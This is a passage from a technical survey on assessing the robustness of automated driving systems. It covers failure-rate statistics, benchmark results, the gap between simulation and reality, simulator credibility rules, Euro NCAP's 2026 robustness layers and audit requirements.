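A single clean run, as in a one-route test, therefore rules out almost no failure rate. Even 300 clean runs are consistent with a collision rate of 1 in 100 crossings, and a single failure among the 300 would raise that upper limit to about 1.6%. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, an assessor would need about 30,000 clean runs, which would take two months on one machine at three minutes each.

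The runs must also be independent. Three hundred consecutive camera frames from one drive are closer to a single observation than to 300. The limit applies only to the mix of scenarios the assessor drew the runs from. If all 300 runs used the same crossing in daylight, the limit does not apply to crossings at night.

Average scores need a confidence interval too. Suppose a car's driving score has a standard deviation of 6 points from run to run. The 95% confidence interval extends about 15 points either side of the average with three runs, and about 2 points with 36. Learned systems also vary because training the same design again produces a slightly different driver. Nguyen and colleagues trained each version of TFv6 three times. One version averaged 52 on Longest6 v2 with a spread of 7 points, while the best version averaged 62 with a spread of 1.

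Testing two systems on the same routes with the same traffic makes the comparison more precise, because a hard route lowers both scores and has less effect on the difference between them. Even so, a difference that looks large may be due to chance. *MOVER* (2026) compared versions of a planner on recorded drives and counted 29 collisions for one and 18 for another, out of 15,357 checks each. That is 38% fewer collisions, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 14% of the time. The paper treats the difference as unresolved and notes that even this calculation understates the role of chance, because many of the checks came from the same scenes.

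### Absolute and relative results together

*Fail2Drive*, by Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), presents a benchmark that reports both kinds of result. It has 100 pairs of short routes. The routes in a pair share the same location and traffic, but one contains a familiar CARLA situation and the other an unfamiliar version, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. They ran seven learned systems three times each. In the results below, TF++ is the predecessor of TFv6, and PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of objects instead of sensor data.

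| Driving score | Familiar routes | Unfamiliar routes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 24.7 | 24.5 | −0.8% |
| UniAD | 47.5 | 44.0 | −7.4% |
| Orion | 53.0 | 51.2 | −3.4% |
| HiP-AD | 74.1 | 67.1 | −9.4% |
| SimLingo | 82.6 | 71.7 | −13.2% |
| TF++ | 83.3 | 75.4 | −9.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 87.8 | 73.3 | −16.5% |

*BLUE* (2026) calculates the percentage change as 100 × (unfamiliar − familiar) / familiar. This is S-RAF's robustness ratio in another form, so SimLingo's −13.2% corresponds to a ratio of 0.868. Like LBC in S-RAF, TCP has the smallest relative loss because it drives badly everywhere. PlanT 2.0 is best on familiar routes and TF++ is best on unfamiliar ones. In general, systems that drove better on familiar routes lost more.

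Readers need both the absolute score and the relative change. They would choose TCP if they saw only the last column, and would miss how heavily PlanT 2.0 depends on familiar situations if they saw only the scores on unfamiliar routes. Gerstenecker and colleagues limit the problem of weak systems with small losses by analyzing in detail only the four systems that scored above 70 on familiar routes.

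The choice of formula matters much less when a car improves on both familiar and unfamiliar routes. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) added a runtime system to SimLingo and raised its score from 82.6 to 89.2 on familiar routes and from 71.7 to 85.4 on unfamiliar ones. The robustness ratio rose from 0.868 to 0.957 without the car becoming worse at ordinary driving.

### Mean or worst case

An average over conditions reflects risk only if its weights match how often the conditions occur. S-RAF gives a faulty speedometer the same weight as bad weather, although most cars encounter rain far more often than a speedometer fault. An assessor who knows the frequencies can weight the conditions accordingly. Without those frequencies, the average depends on which conditions the tester happened to include.

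Scoring a system by its worst case requires no weights, and it matches Freiesleben and Grote's definition, in which one bad case breaks robustness. In *Fail2Drive*, the average success rate fell by 22.8%, but the four best systems went from near-perfect results to zero in one type of scenario. It puts a wall across the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. The four included TF++, whose lidar should have detected a solid surface.

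A worst-case score may depend on one unlucky run, and it can only get worse as the tester adds conditions. An assessor should therefore rerun the worst condition many times and report the new results rather than the result that singled it out. Systems also have to be tested under the same conditions, or the one tested under the most conditions is at a disadvantage.

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, argue against reducing the results to one figure. In a simulator based on recorded drives, they changed up to three of five factors at once: scene, season, weather, time of day and types of road user. Moving from country to city or from day to night lowered performance by about 31% each, while moderate rain lowered it by about 7%. The effects didn't simply add up, so an average of the single changes would not have shown how they interact. Some pairs of changes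 partly canceled out, but changing the season and going from day to night together was especially harmful.

A profile with a separate result for each driving condition lets an assessor set a separate tolerance for each one. An operator whose cars never leave the city can ignore the result for country roads. But the profile can't rank cars when one is better at night and another in rain.

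## Checking that the simulator can be trusted

A driving score measures how well a car drove in a simulator, and it applies to the road only as far as the simulator resembles the road. Before using simulated results as evidence, an assessor has to know how much the two differ, which is called the reality gap. Practitioners at Volvo rated this problem among their most important open questions about testing.

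### Where the errors come from

Sensor data is one source of difference between simulation and real driving. Simulated camera images may lack the noise and reflections of real ones, and simulated lidar points may be too clean. A network trained on real images may therefore drive worse in simulation, while a system that has trouble with noisy lidar data may drive better.

The simulated car may also brake, steer or grip the road differently from the real one.

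The simulated behavior of other road users is harder to check, because nobody has a formula for how people drive. An error in that behavior produces an error in the estimated crash rate. In the earlier example of importance sampling, the estimated rate was 1 in 100,000. If drivers on real roads make the dangerous cut-in twice as often as the tester assumed, the true rate is 1 in 50,000, and running more simulations would not reveal the mistake.

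The last source is timing, because a simulator that waits for the driving software to respond leaves out the software's delays. More realistic images can make this harder to fix. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the simulation company rFpro built an engine that reproduces motion blur, reflections and the line-by-line exposure of real cameras, but had to move away from real-time simulation to do so. A tester who wants to run the car's actual computer at its normal speed may therefore have to accept simpler images.

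### The same tests, from fully simulated to fully real

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured the gap with a model car on indoor tracks a few meters across. They ran matching tests in four ways:

- Software-in-the-loop: the car, the track and the sensor data are all simulated.
- Vehicle-in-the-loop: a real car moves across a real floor, but its driving software receives only simulated sensor data.
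- Mixed reality: the software receives data from the car's real sensors, with simulated obstacles inserted.
- Real world: nothing is simulated.

The researchers tested two driving systems. One was an end-to-end network that steered from camera images and had learned from 50 laps of the real track. The other was a modular system that detected obstacles with lidar and planned a path around them. The easy course had two obstacles on straight sections, while the hard course had one on a bend and another right after it. A third course was in a different room, with a different floor and background. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

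| Failed runs | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
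| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Pure simulation overestimated failures in some cases and underestimated them in others. In simulation, the end-to-end system failed on a course that the real car completed every time, and passed in a room where the real car always failed. Simulation also missed every failure of the modular system on the hard course.

To find out why, the researchers gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles instead of letting it detect them. It then completed all eight runs, in simulation and in reality, and the distance between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 meters to 0.25 meters. The failures therefore came from lidar detection, and they had not shown up in simulation because the simulated data was too clean. The crash rates for Autoware in the previous sections leave out failures of this kind, because those studies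 also gave the system true positions.

The simulated car also moved differently from the real one. Its left turns were 45% too tight and its right turns 14% too tight. Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that the simulator's vehicle model had been calibrated on right turns, while the real car steers differently to each side. Their acceleration figures contradict each other, since they report that the simulated car traveled 30% too far in three seconds at an average speed 70% too low. But the errors in movement mattered less than the sensor data did. Using a real car with simulated images didn't prevent any of the end-to-end system's false failures on the hard course.

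Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in every row. Its images also scored 0.93 for structural similarity to real ones, compared with 0.21 for fully simulated images. The high score is unsurprising because most of each image came from a real camera, so the matching failure counts are better evidence. The inserted obstacles weren't always in the right place. When two of them stood 1.6 meters away, their outlines overlapped with those of the real obstacles by only 29%.

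The number of runs was small. If the failure rate were the same in simulation and reality, a split as extreme as 5 to 0 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, but one as extreme as the modular system's 4 to 0 would occur about 8% of the time. The car was a toy-sized model and the simulator's graphics were basic, which may have widened the gap. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect full-scale cars and industrial simulators to have similar problems, though of a different size. The experiment also didn't measure errors in imitating other road users, because the obstacles never moved, or errors caused by differing software delays, because all the driving software ran on the same workstation to keep its delays equal.

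The researchers suggest using vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed-reality tests to replay cases that failed in simulation. This would have exposed the end-to-end system's false failures on the hard course, but not the missed failures, because those runs passed in simulation and would not have been replayed. Tian and colleagues' check had the same limitation, since it recreated only simulated failures with a real car. An assessor should also rerun a random sample of the simulated passes on the track.

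### Do relative scores survive?

Developers can defend an imperfect simulator by arguing that only comparisons matter. If the simulator makes every result look a little too good, the robustness ratio may still be right. The invented scores below show when this argument holds.

| | Clear weather | Rain | Robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| In simulation | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| On the road, if the simulator is equally wrong in both | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
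| On the road, if the simulated rain is too mild | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

In the second row, each real score is 0.9 times the simulated one, so the error cancels out. In the third row, the factor is 0.9 in clear weather but only 0.6 in rain. In general,

real ratio = simulated ratio × (factor in rain / factor in clear weather).

If the tolerance is a ratio of at least 0.7, the car passes in simulation but fails on the road.

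The defense also depends on whether robustness is calculated as a ratio of scores or as a drop in score. When the two factors are equal, the ratio stays the same, but the drop still changes from 0.20 in simulation to 0.18 on the road. A simulator that is wrong by the same amount in both conditions, instead of by the same factor, preserves the drop but not the ratio.

The assessor can't know that the factors are equal without testing the real car in rain, which is the kind of test simulation was supposed to replace. One reason to expect them to differ is that a simulator needs an extra model to produce rain, and that model can be wrong even if the rest of the simulator is right.

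The defense failed in the experiment with the model car. On the hard course, the modular system performed perfectly in simulation and the end-to-end system very poorly. In reality, the end-to-end system completed every run and the modular system only half. The ratio also didn't carry over from simulation to reality. With the easy course as the undisturbed condition and the new room as the disturbed one, the end-to-end system kept all of its success rate in simulation and none of it in reality.

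That comparison was between a camera system and a lidar system, and a simulator's errors can easily affect the two differently. The defense is more plausible for two versions of the same software with the same sensors, because the errors are more likely to affect both in the same way.

### Disagreement between simulators and between runs

Two simulators can produce opposite results for the same concrete scenario even if neither has a programming error. Take the earlier pedestrian crossing, with the car 25 meters away at 50 km/h, and suppose the system needs 0.7 seconds to react. If one simulator lets the car brake at 7 meters per second squared, the car has 0.8 seconds to react and stops in time. If another allows only 6, perhaps because it models a heavier car or worn tires, the car has 0.64 seconds and reaches the crossing at 11 km/h. Both values are realistic for some cars on some roads,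 so the assessor has to find out which one describes this car.

Running a test in a second simulator is therefore an easy way to find results that depend on modeling choices. The EU similarly asks manufacturers to compare different modeling approaches where possible. But agreement between simulators proves less than disagreement, because they may share the same flaw. If neither simulator makes the road slippery in rain, a car that would skid on a real wet road will pass in both.

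Repeated runs of the same test in one simulator can also lead to different verdicts, as Bulat and colleagues showed by repeating a scenario in CARLA. The differences can come from the simulator, the driving software or the order in which the two exchange data. If a car fails a test in 20% of runs, two assessors who each run it once have a 32% chance of reaching opposite verdicts. Ten runs have an 89% chance of including at least one failure.

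Engineers can fix every random choice so that a run repeats exactly. This helps them investigate a failure, but a car that fails 20% of the time may then appear to pass every time. A simulator can also mislead by being more consistent than the real car. On the hard course, the real modular system failed four of eight nominally identical runs, while the simulated one passed all eight.

For any model with a random element, the EU's rules require the manufacturer to measure how much the results vary and to make it possible to rerun the model with identical results.

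### A credibility assessment, step by step

Simulator credibility is documented evidence that a simulator is accurate enough for the conclusion drawn from it. Part 4 of Annex III to EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets out what a manufacturer must document in a "simulation handbook". The March 2026 amendment left this part unchanged. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) has an almost identical scheme for driver assistance systems. The main difference is that the EU text mostly uses "shall" where the UN text uses "should".

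The assessor begins with a specific statement of the simulator's intended use, such as "measuring the smallest gap to a crossing pedestrian at 30 to 60 km/h, on dry roads in daylight". "Testing pedestrian safety" is too vague. The manufacturer must state the simulator's assumptions and limits, and the assessment result defines the conditions in which the simulator may serve as evidence. How thorough the assessment must be depends on how much harm a wrong result could cause and how much the simulated results influence the driving system, so a simulator used to show that a car avoids pedestrians needs a full assessment.

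The next two checks, verification and validation, are easily confused. Verification means checking that the programmers implemented the equations correctly. The manufacturer has to look for coding errors, estimate rounding errors and search for combinations of inputs that make the simulation unstable or unrealistic. To validate the simulator, the manufacturer checks whether its results match the real world, which requires data from a track or road. It can compare how often the car detects an object, how the car's position and speed change, or when it starts to brake.

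The European Commission lets manufacturers validate the sensor models, the vehicle model, the whole system, or any combination of these. Validating the parts separately may not be enough. In the experiment with the model car, the simulated path closely matched the real one when the system received true obstacle positions, but not when it had to use its lidar. The manufacturer must also document how it calibrated the simulator and which data it used for validation, but the rules don't expressly require separate data for calibration and validation. A simulator calibrated and validated only on right turns would look accurate even if it simulated left turns badly.

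Validation needs an acceptance threshold, but the law doesn't specify a number. The manufacturer chooses the measures and the threshold, then must justify why the remaining difference between simulation and reality is acceptable for the purpose of the test. Two manufacturers could therefore accept very different errors. Under the EU text, the validation scenarios should also be sufficient for the simulator to perform the same way in other scenarios, which no finite set of tests can guarantee. The UN text more realistically calls for confidence that it will.

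The manufacturer then has to estimate the uncertainty of the results and, depending on its size, add a safety margin. In an invented example, the manufacturer stages the pedestrian crossing 20 times on a track with a dummy and simulates each run. The simulator overstates the smallest gap between car and dummy by 0.15 meters on average and by 0.25 meters in the worst run. If the real gap must be at least 1.0 meter, a cautious assessor would require at least 1.25 meters in simulation. The clean run, with a gap of 1.4 meters, still passes, but a simulated gap of 1.2 meters no longer does.

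Even this margin isn't certain. Twenty runs show only, with 95% confidence, that the error exceeds 0.25 meters in fewer than 14% of similar cases. If every track run used a clean lens, the margin doesn't apply to a dirty one until someone has done track runs with real dirt on the lens.

Simulators need version control because they change often, and an update that makes wet roads more slippery can turn old passes into failures. The manufacturer has to store every version that produced data for approval and be able to trace each result to the version and settings that produced it. The manufacturer can reuse validation results from earlier assessments, so the assessor should check whether the relevant models have changed since then.

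The last item is staff competence, which matters because an accurate simulator can still mislead someone who uses it outside its limits. Manufacturers must document the skills and training of the people who validate the simulator and those who run the tests. Read literally, the EU text forbids the authority to defer to the manufacturer's judgment of this competence, while the UN text advises the assessor not to override that judgment. The passages are otherwise so similar that one of them is probably a drafting mistake, but an authority that doubts a team's competence would need to know which one is wrong.

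Under both regulations, the assessor reviews the documents and may carry out physical tests of the complete simulator. UNECE's text adds that if the virtual and physical results don't match well enough, the assessor may ask for either set of tests to be repeated, and the manufacturer has to explain the difference.

### The new UN rules and the ISO standard

UN Regulation No. 185 takes the same general approach. According to Sidley, the draft of its global counterpart requires simulators to be credible and well understood, and authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* notes that manufacturers must also show that their track and road tests are credible. This is reasonable, since a foam dummy on a track may not reflect radar as a person does.

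The details are still under discussion. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) covers simulator credibility. The co-chair of the drafting group told a UN session in March 2026 that the regulations rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

One open question is how authorities should run the confirmatory tests that check a manufacturer's evidence. In April 2026, SAE, an engineering association, proposed that these tests should verify the accuracy of the manufacturer's own testing (SAE's *ADS* (2026)). Five days later, the European Commission's *ADS* (2026) proposed allowing virtual confirmatory tests, provided they stay within the simulator's scope and capability. A virtual test could reveal that a manufacturer misreported its results or chose convenient scenarios. But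 if the authority uses the manufacturer's simulator, the test will reproduce the simulator's errors, so the modular system on the hard course would have passed again.

UN experts also want to extend virtual testing to other vehicle regulations. France's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) reports that most participants at a workshop in May favored starting from the text of the automated driving regulation. They still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins, credibility levels and the skills auditors need. On these points, the existing rules leave the most to the manufacturer.

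In autumn 2026, ISO published a common method for judging simulators, ISO/PAS 34506:2026. It is the first international standard for qualifying virtual test environments for automated vehicles, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", requires less agreement within ISO than a full international standard. The University of Warwick and Transport Canada, the Canadian transport ministry, led the work.

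The standard qualifies a simulator at three levels: how well it performs, how it was developed, and how it is used. A simulator can fail at one level and pass at the others. One may match the track data perfectly, but only because its developers adjusted it to those runs. Another may be accurate and carefully built, but an engineer may use it to test driving on snow when its tire model covers only dry asphalt.

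Manufacturers can use the standard to support an application under Regulation No. 185, but it doesn't replace the regulation's requirements. The standard should also help an authority in one country understand a credibility assessment made in another.

### Simulators that learn from recordings

Many developers now use simulators built partly from trained neural networks. Some use neural rendering, in which a network rebuilds a recorded street or makes computer graphics look like photographs. Others use world models, such as Waymo's World Model and Wayve's GAIA-3, which learn from recorded drives to generate what the sensors would receive next.

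These simulators can produce much more realistic images, which addresses the largest problem in the experiment with the model car. But Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that neural rendering can introduce visual errors and invented details, takes more computing power, and doesn't correct the simulated car's movements.

Realistic images can also make mistakes harder to notice. A tester will spot a crude pedestrian, but may not notice when a convincing one disappears for two frames. If the car then fails to brake, the simulator is at fault. A conventional simulator stores the pedestrian's exact position, so the tester can calculate the distance between the car and the pedestrian directly. If a world model produces only sensor data, the tester has to estimate that distance from the data, which adds another source of error.

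Another risk arises when a company trains its world model and its driving system on the same recordings. If those recordings include few people in wheelchairs, the driving system may be bad at recognizing them and the world model may rarely generate them, so the test would miss the weakness.

The EU's credibility rules apply to any simulation model or virtual toolchain, so they formally cover these simulators. Manufacturers can readily meet some of the requirements by storing each version of a network, documenting its training data, measuring how much its results vary and fixing the random choices to repeat a run. Others are much harder to meet. Engineers can compare a braking equation with an exact solution, but no exact solution exists for how a street should look. They can measure a tire's grip and enter it into a conventional simulator, but a network's millions or billions of parameters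 have no individual physical meaning. The rules also require manufacturers to search for inputs that produce unrealistic behavior, but a world model accepts too many inputs to search thoroughly.

The new ISO standard may not close this gap yet. Highways News reports that Wayve, which contributed to it, welcomed its publication but said it looked forward to the standard developing further "to cover the latest advances in simulation methods".

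Until better methods exist, an assessor can test a learned simulator on drives kept out of its training data. The assessor has the simulator recreate each drive, gives the driving system both the real and the generated sensor data, and compares how the system responds. This measures how differences between the two affect driving, rather than how realistic the images look to a person. The test works only for recorded situations, and only close to the path the original car took. An assessor can't use it to check a generated tornado, for example, because there is no real drive to compare it with. A failure in the generated tornado can still help engineers find a weakness to investigate by other means, but a pass is weak evidence that the car would cope with a real one.

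## Agreeing on one assessment

Even with a credible simulator, developers and regulators have to agree on which disturbances to test and how much loss to accept. Several groups have proposed ways to do this. The most advanced scheme is already in use, though not for driverless cars.

### Euro NCAP's 2026 rating

The crash-testing program Euro NCAP has counted robustness toward its star ratings since January 2026. It rates driver assistance, such as automatic emergency braking. An automated driving system would need much more testing, because nobody is there to brake if it fails.

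*Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, describes how carmakers, test laboratories and technical experts developed the method over three years. Laboratories had noticed that some cars behaved inconsistently when a test differed slightly from the official procedure. The group looked for variations that contribute to real crashes, challenge current systems and can be repeated on a test track.

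In Euro NCAP's frontal and lane-departure tests, about 80% of the score comes from the standard range of speeds and impact positions. Another 10% comes from the extended range, which has harder cases such as higher speeds or a smaller overlap between the car and the object in its path. The last 10% comes from "robustness layers", which are disturbances added to a standard test.

Widening the ranges makes the tests harder to prepare for. The old test of how a car reacts when the car ahead brakes had four cases, which combined one pair of speeds and one impact position with two following distances and two braking rates. The new test has 11 pairs of speeds and 7 impact positions, or up to 77 combinations before anyone adds a robustness layer.

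A car can earn points for robustness layers in a scenario only if it earns at least 50% of that scenario's standard-range points. This rule excludes systems like LBC, which in the S-RAF experiment kept a large share of its score under disturbance but drove badly even without it.

Euro NCAP checks one of its two groups of layers, "decision and control", on a test track. These layers include small changes to the other road user's speed, acceleration, starting position or heading, and having a person instead of a robot drive the test car normally. The manufacturer first predicts how the car will perform, by simulating the tests or simply stating a result. Euro NCAP then selects tests at random, along with one layer for each scenario. With the layer added, the car must do at least as well as the manufacturer predicted for the nearest standard case. If it doesn't, the layer fails for that scenario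 and the remaining tests go ahead without it.

Predictions from simulation have an advantage in the scoring rules, Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026). The rules give these scores when Euro NCAP runs five verification tests in the standard range:

| Tests in which the car matched the prediction | Score if the prediction came from accepted simulation | Score if the manufacturer only stated it |
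|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

If the simulation doesn't meet Euro NCAP's acceptance criteria, the stricter column applies. This gives manufacturers a reason to build accurate simulators, and the track tests show whether the simulators are accurate.

The "perception" layers cover the other road user's type and appearance, bad weather, darkness, glare, roadside clutter and partly hidden pedestrians or cyclists. For these layers, Euro NCAP relies mainly on the manufacturer's own evidence. Its *Field Data Template* (2026) has spaces for the software version, the distance driven in each kind of condition, the detection rate and the false alarm rate. Euro NCAP sets no minimum for any of these figures, and manufacturers may leave out those they consider commercially sensitive. Euro NCAP accepts some loss of performance as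 long as the function remains available.

Manufacturers must also provide at least three video clips, each three to five seconds long, for every kind of road user and condition they claim their system can handle. Because they choose the clips, a manufacturer whose system misses most pedestrians in low sun could probably still supply three good ones. The clips show that the system can work in those conditions, but not how often it does.

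This evidence can count for more than the track tests. For a pedestrian crossing from the near side of the road, Euro NCAP's rules list ten applicable layers, six of which rely on field data. A manufacturer claiming only those six would receive 60% of the robustness points for the scenario. Euro NCAP may request track tests of some perception layers, including clutter and headlamp glare, but doesn't routinely do so. Palao and colleagues acknowledge that the program isn't fully independent in this area and describe the arrangement as transitional.

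Euro NCAP sets the list of disturbances, the entry condition, the weights and the method for checking predictions. The manufacturer still decides which layers to claim and what evidence to offer for perception. Because the layers carry so little weight, a car can get a good rating without being very robust, but Euro NCAP expects to increase their weight in later versions. From 2029 it wants manufacturers to declare the full range of speeds, positions and angles at which a system works, so that assessors can test anywhere within it.

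### Small changes to the scene

Before introducing the layers, Euro NCAP's researchers tested four cars with small changes to the scenarios. They started with a pedestrian dummy crossing from the far side of the road. In some runs they added a speed bump, a parked car or traffic cones. In others they dressed the dummy in a high-visibility jacket or a dark dress, added a second pedestrian, or made the test car weave by 0.2 or 0.4 meters. They also turned a stationary target car by 45, 135 or 180 degrees.

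Most systems coped with wider ranges of speed and position until they had very little time to react. Some cars that did well in the ordinary test braked much less effectively when a minor disturbance was added, such as a row of cones beside their path. Changes to the other road user's speed, heading or starting position generally worsened performance more than changes to the scenery, although the scenery was critical for some cars.

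The researchers graded each change only by the share of runs in which performance fell: none, fewer than half, more than half, or all. The experiment shows that a high score can hide a serious weakness, but it cannot show how common such weaknesses are among cars on sale, because it covered only four cars and the grades were so broad.

To find the source of such losses, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues recorded what a production camera and a production radar detected during track tests in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*. The camera did much worse at night. When the target car faced a different direction, the camera missed it more often beyond 100 meters and misjudged its distance closer in. None of the layers affected the radar much.

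Euro NCAP intended the change of heading to test a car's decisions, not its perception. Perez and colleagues conclude that the two can't be fully separated. This doesn't affect the rating, because Euro NCAP scores the behavior of the whole car, but it means an engineer can't tell from a failed layer which part of the system to fix.

Crash records helped in deciding which changes were worth testing. For *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues worked with researchers from Volvo and Toyota to study German and Swedish crashes. The car and the pedestrian were both moving straight ahead on crossing paths in 52–69% of crashes between cars and pedestrians, and these crashes accounted for 63–82% of the deaths. Something blocked the view in 41% of these cases in the German data, and in at least 37% in Swedish insurance data.

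The sources also differed on where pedestrians crossed. In the German data, 23% of the crossing cases happened at a designated pedestrian crossing, compared with 61% in the Swedish data. Laboratories could therefore rank the same cars differently depending on which country's crashes they used to weight their scenarios. The 2026 tests also add only one layer at a time, as Petersson and colleagues point out, so they don't cover a pedestrian whose speed and heading both differ from the standard test.

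### General standards with a driving layer below

Tamponi and colleagues propose a structure that would apply to many kinds of AI. A general standard would define the terms, principles and minimum evidence for every system. Each field would have its own standard under the general one, listing the disturbances that matter in that field, their causes and ways to reduce their effects. A public repository would link each disturbance to suitable tests, measures and benchmarks, and to the known limits of each method.

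If the camera lens were dirty, the general standard would require the assessor to state what must stay stable and under which changes. The driving standard would list dirt on the lens as one such change, and might separate dust from mud because they hide different amounts of the image. The repository would contain routines for simulating both, perhaps with a warning that the mud routine had never been compared with real mud.

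Tamponi and colleagues want the repository because standards take years to write and testing methods change faster. The European standards organizations would maintain it, and developers could propose methods and share their experience between official updates. Developers might mostly propose tests that their own systems pass, so the organizations would also need contributions from independent laboratories.

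The proposal responds to conflicting demands on the EU's AI standards. The European Commission's research center wants a small number of general standards, with additions for particular sectors only when strictly necessary. The formal request to the standards organizations is for at least a range of technical options that developers can choose from to suit their system's purpose. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards alone can meet that request. To address concerns about fragmentation, they propose building every specialized standard on the same general one.

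The AI Act doesn't apply directly to cars that go through type approval, so vehicle regulators would have to adopt the structure separately. Adopting it would settle the vocabulary and the list of disturbances, and narrow the choice of tests. Tamponi and colleagues want guidance on setting thresholds but propose no numbers, because the acceptable loss depends on how the system is used and what a failure could cause.

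### What an audit should record

A tester reports what happened in the runs, while an auditor has to judge whether those runs, together with logs and documents, support the robustness claim. In October 2026 Owotogbe and colleagues published a list of 43 requirements for such an audit. They screened 2,890 publications, derived the requirements from the 74 they kept, and asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement from 1 to 5.

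Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.2% expressed agreement, 12.9% were neutral and 5.9% expressed disagreement. Support was highest, at 88.3%, for making audit tools compatible with the system's existing infrastructure. These requirements drew the most disagreement or the most neutral answers:

| An audit should... | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use standardized robustness metrics | 82.8% | 6.3% | 10.9% |
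| Use standardized tools | 78.1% | 12.5% | 9.4% |
| Provide dashboards and visualizations | 76.6% | 14.1% | 9.4% |
| Involve stakeholders according to risk | 71.9% | 19.5% | 8.6% |
| Apply fixes during training | 73.4% | 21.1% | 5.5% |
| Include independent review | 75.8% | 20.3% | 3.9% |

Standardized metrics drew the most disagreement, though only 14 people (10.9%) disagreed. Their disagreement is a problem for anyone who wants a single assessment, because results from different measures are hard to compare. In their comments, practitioners generally supported common measures but wanted freedom to choose methods that suit the system. One warned against letting standards hold back new ways of testing.

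One practitioner thought the list confused auditing with engineering by including the requirement about fixes during training. Owotogbe and colleagues reworded the requirement so that the auditor checks whether a fix works instead of applying it. An auditor who had retrained the network to cope with mud would find it hard to assess the result independently.

Two practitioners noticed that the list left out parts supplied by other companies. Owotogbe and colleagues added a 44th requirement, which the participants didn't rate. It requires auditors to identify outside models, data and services, assess how a failure or change in them could affect the system, and state how limited access to them weakens the conclusion. For a carmaker that buys its camera network from a supplier, this may be the most useful item on the list.

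The high level of agreement is less impressive than it looks. Participants rated each requirement separately and didn't have to choose between them, and few people would deny that an auditor should check the quality of the data. More than half of the participants were aged 18 to 24, and about four in five had at most three years' experience of assessing robustness. The survey covered AI in general, not cars, and nobody has yet tested the list in a real audit.

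The list specifies what an auditor should record, including the system's boundaries, the conditions tested, the acceptance criteria and any missing evidence. Developers and auditors still have to choose the disturbances, the measures and the tolerance.

### Shared scenarios and shared baselines

Other projects start from traffic scenarios. ISO 34502, an international standard from 2022, describes how to use scenarios to evaluate an automated driving system during development. It groups critical scenarios by whether the danger comes from other traffic, the system's perception, or control of the vehicle. A car that cuts in is a traffic problem, glare is a perception problem, and a gust of wind affects control. These groups help testers notice gaps in a set of scenarios, such as one with many dangerous drivers but no dirty sensors.

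The standard covers limited-access roads, such as motorways, and excludes cybersecurity. An assessor could use its method to test a system at a city pedestrian crossing, but couldn't cite the standard as covering that test. The standard also doesn't provide a tolerance for each disturbance.

SUNRISE, a research project that the EU funded from 2022 to 2025, developed a framework for choosing, running and evaluating test scenarios. The framework connects separate scenario databases so that an assessor can search them together for scenarios that fit the ODD. The assessor then assigns each concrete scenario to simulation, a test track or another test environment, runs it, and examines the coverage and results. The framework specifies how to organize the evidence and makes it easier for two assessors to use the same scenarios, but the developer or regulator still has to supply the criteria for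 passing.

Two assessors who use the same scenarios may also compare their results with different baselines. *Harmonized Approaches for Baseline Creation in Prospective Safety Performance Assessment*, by Wimmer, Op den Camp and colleagues, comes from P.E.A.R.S., a group that is trying to make simulated safety studies comparable. It was founded in 2012 and had grown to 31 companies, universities and research organizations. Its members use "baseline" to mean what happens in a set of scenarios without the technology being assessed, whereas in a robustness test the baseline is the same system without the disturbance.

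Wimmer and colleagues distinguish three ways to build their kind of baseline: reproducing recorded traffic or crashes unchanged, modifying them, or generating artificial cases from traffic statistics. Studies that build their baselines differently may not be comparable, even if they simulate the same system with the same models. Testers who report a 20% loss "from the baseline" in a robustness claim should therefore specify which baseline they used and how they built it.

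### One complete robustness claim

The following claim is for an invented robotaxi. Every number in it is invented too.

| Part of the claim | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Robotaxi with driving software 4.2, one front camera and one roof lidar |
| Domain | City streets in daylight, dry or wet, at up to 50 km/h |
| Situation | A pedestrian in plain view steps off the curb at 0.8 to 2.0 meters per second. The car is traveling at 30 to 50 km/h, and a careful driver could stop in time |
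| Behavior measured | Smallest gap to the pedestrian, and needless emergency stops when nobody is crossing |
| Undisturbed baseline | The same software in the same scenarios, with a clean lens |
| Disturbance and severity | Simulated mud in random patterns covering 5–10% of the front camera lens, for the whole run |
| Tolerance | A gap under 1.0 meter in at most 1.5% of encounters and at most 1 percentage point more often than with a clean lens; no contact in any run; needless stops in at most 2% of runs |
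| Number of runs | 3,000 with a pedestrian and 3,000 without, each with a clean and a dirty lens, making 12,000 in total |
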